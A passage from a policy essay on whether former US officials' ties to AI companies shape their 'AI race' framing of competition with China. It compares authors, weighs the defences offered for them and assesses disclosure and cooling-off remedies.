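Both men also have business backgrounds. The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Jon Rosenwasser* says that he founded and runs an advisory firm, Four Corners Analysis, but names no clients. The Cipher Brief's *Alvin W. Graylin* says that Graylin has more than 35 years' experience in AI, semiconductors and related fields, including extensive work in the United States and China. Graylin makes a similar argument under his own name, though he accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real. A long career in both countries could make someone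 dislike trade barriers between them, so a comparison author may be biased in the opposite direction.

The third candidate is a volume from RAND and a University of Pennsylvania research centre, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Its six contributors disagree about racing:

- Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could make war less likely, because the danger lies in a long period when neither side knows what the other can do.
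- Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety.
- James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival, and worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction.
- Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a state might attack simply because it believes a rival is about to gain such an ability.
- Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

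The cartel proposal shows that knowing who would gain is not enough to tell whether an author is biased. Vaynman and Volpe point out that companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from governments and protection from being shut out of valuable markets. If a laboratory's adviser had proposed the cartel, critics would have noticed at once that it favours established companies.

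The volume is an imperfect comparison. RAND and the university commissioned papers about a race, so the authors could hardly avoid the word "race". Most of them are also scholars rather than former senior officials. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, so he doesn't belong in a group without ties. RAND's project also takes money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

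Tal Feldman, who wrote one of the 2026 essays with Sullivan, may be the clearest example of a technical expert without a tie. According to Kuttner, Feldman built AI tools for the State Department, the Pentagon and the Federal Reserve, then went to law school instead of to Silicon Valley. He has called for tough rules on AI that sways voters, but he too worries about competition with China. In an article with Laura Galante, a former intelligence official, he described Chinese work on technical standards as a "bid to define the default settings of the modern world".

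### What so small a comparison can show

Race framing seems rarer among authors without a known tie. Six of the eight entries in the table, all but Hurd's and Sullivan's, present AI as a contest the United States must win. Of the four texts by Kahl, Mitre, Rosenwasser and Graylin, who have no known tie, only Kahl's first clearly does.

This difference could easily be luck. Seven of the twelve texts use the frame. Of the 495 ways to pick four texts out of twelve, 75 include at most one that uses it, so if ties made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 15 percent of the time. Someone could also reasonably count Kahl and Mitre's article as race framing, since they want the United States to win most of their five races, which would raise the figure to 41 percent. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest because Kahl wrote or co-wrote three of the four texts,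 and nobody chose any of the twelve at random.

Both groups ask for public money and faster government use of AI about equally often. They differ more in where the money would go, with authors who have no known ties giving more attention to displaced workers. The difference is one of degree, since Nakasone also raised displaced workers with congressional staff and Sullivan wanted help for workers moving into more skilled jobs.

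A larger sample would help. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. Dozens of respondents put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. Alarm about AI is therefore common among officials, though fear of losing control is usually an argument for caution rather than for racing. A survey with questions about China and about each person's outside work would be a much better test than a dozen essays.

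Serving officials talk about an AI race too. A Brookings podcast on the subject opened with recordings of two members of Trump's cabinet, one of whom said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Former officials could easily have picked up the phrase while in government.

### Arguments over how much ties should matter

People who defend these authors often say that expertise comes with ties, and they are partly right. Amodei and Pottinger's forecast for 2027 drew on knowledge that few people outside an AI laboratory could have had. Former officials without ties are also getting harder to find. The Revolving Door Project counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by August 2026, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

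Most of the recommendations in the table do not depend on inside knowledge. Kahl, for example, criticised the chip sales using a rough estimate that American companies control 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies 10 percent. Some former officials also manage without corporate work. Kuttner's examples include Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law at the Justice Department, and Rohit Chopra, who ran the consumer finance regulator. But both were known for policing companies, so they may have had fewer offers to refuse than a former national security adviser.

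Another defence is that rival interests cancel out. If one adviser's client wants chip controls and another's opposes them, readers should hear both sides. This defence works fairly well for chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Nvidia calls the controls "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter ones.

It works much less well where the companies agree. Laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would all gain from faster data centre construction and more government purchases of AI. Those who might lose, such as taxpayers and households near the sites, do not have a former national security adviser on retainer. They also face well-funded lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to the Revolving Door Project, and both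 paid outside firms as well.

The critics have funders and political aims of their own. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. Its article nevertheless criticises the foundation's influence on Biden's AI policy and names Amodei as a key figure in spreading the ideas behind that policy. The article is more credible because this criticism goes against its funder's apparent interest.

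The Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Its tracker covers only Biden's officials, although Transformer shows that Trump officials also came from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI. Counting hires also cannot show that anyone's advice changed. These are good reasons to check the critics' claims and ask them for the same disclosures, but they do not excuse a former official who does not disclose a client.

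Finally, whether an argument is sound does not depend on who is paid. Much of the race framing, for example, rests on the claim that China is racing to build AGI, and readers can weigh the evidence for that claim without knowing anyone's income. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has also made no concerted move to centralize control of computing power, which a state AGI project would need. But China's new five-year plan says the country will explore paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it.

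Readers are less able to judge a claim that an author asks them to take on trust, such as a forecast based on unreleased models or an impression gained from secret briefings. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials eventually decided that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence officials have some means of judging such a claim, but magazine readers have almost none, so they need to know about an author's ties.

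### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to name clients in the author note. With a few extra words, The New York Times could have written that Buchanan "advises Anthropic, which supports tighter chip controls".

Confidentiality agreements are the main obstacle to disclosure. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2025) sensibly requires an author whose financial interest is covered by such an agreement to say so and to give as much information as the agreement allows. An author could write, for example, that he advises an AI laboratory he cannot name. Some clients would dislike even that, and he might lose work over it. The form also includes a question about whether any outside party had the right to review the text before it circulated, which would be useful for a former official whose employer checks what he publishes.

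Telling an editor about a tie does not ensure that readers learn of it. In its 2016 policy, Brookings promised that relevant disclosures "will" appear on the published piece, and that a piece with nothing to disclose would say so. In the 2025 version, it says only that relevant interests "may" be disclosed to the public. An editor who follows the newer wording can know about an author's client and not tell readers. Even full disclosure has limits, since people in experiments tended to make too little allowance for a conflict they knew about.

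The notes would be much more useful if they gave the start date and size of each interest. A start date would help readers judge whether an opinion came before the money, and would have answered several of the open questions about Buchanan and Sullivan. Brookings asks about interests worth more than $10,000 in total over the past year, including those of immediate family. Notes could give broad ranges above that level, which would protect some privacy while distinguishing the fee for a single speech from a large retainer. Ranges would work less well for shares in private companies, which are hard to value, and for very rich authors such as Schmidt, for whom a $10,000 holding would be trivial.

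Longer cooling-off periods would be more drastic. Rogelberg reported that Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after he resigned. Hurd, Nakasone and Buchanan each had a role at a laboratory within about five months of leaving office. A one-year ban on paid work for AI companies would have stopped all four. It would have missed Schmidt, who invested while he held his government posts, and Sullivan, unless it also covered investors. A ban would also make it harder for the government to recruit technical specialists, who could not work in their own field for a year after leaving. And it would keep people who know how foreign spies operate away from companies that need to protect their models.

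The Revolving Door Project would instead restrict former officials' return to government. This would address Kuttner's worry that companies pay for access to future officials, because a company has less reason to court someone who cannot return to a senior job. But it would exclude many Democrats with recent experience of AI. A narrower rule could let them return but bar them from decisions about a former client for several years. The government would lose less expertise, though ethics staff would have to enforce the rule.

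Ethics officials could read Schmidt's disclosure form, but the public could not. Public filings for advisory board members would solve this problem, and Senator Warren's bill would have partly solved it by making recusals public. But members would lose privacy, and some experts with complicated finances would probably refuse to serve.

Public disclosure forms can also leave out what a fund owns. ProPublica's *Kevin Warsh* reproduces the disclosures of Warsh, a financier whom Trump nominated to lead the Federal Reserve. They list one fund worth between $250,000 and $500,000 whose holdings Warsh did not disclose because of an earlier confidentiality agreement. He promised to sell the fund if confirmed. An advisory board member with a similar fund could own part of an AI company without the public knowing.

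Officials also need time to check the forms. Samantha Power, who ran the US foreign aid agency under Biden, filed a report when she left office, and an agency ethics official certified it in May 2025. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics declined to certify it the following January because it was "unable to certify within a reasonable timeframe" (*Samantha Power 2025 278TERM*, 2025). The office did not accuse her of anything in its note. Requiring hundreds of part-time advisers to file the same long form would add to this work, so a short public list of each adviser's AI and defence interests might be more practical.
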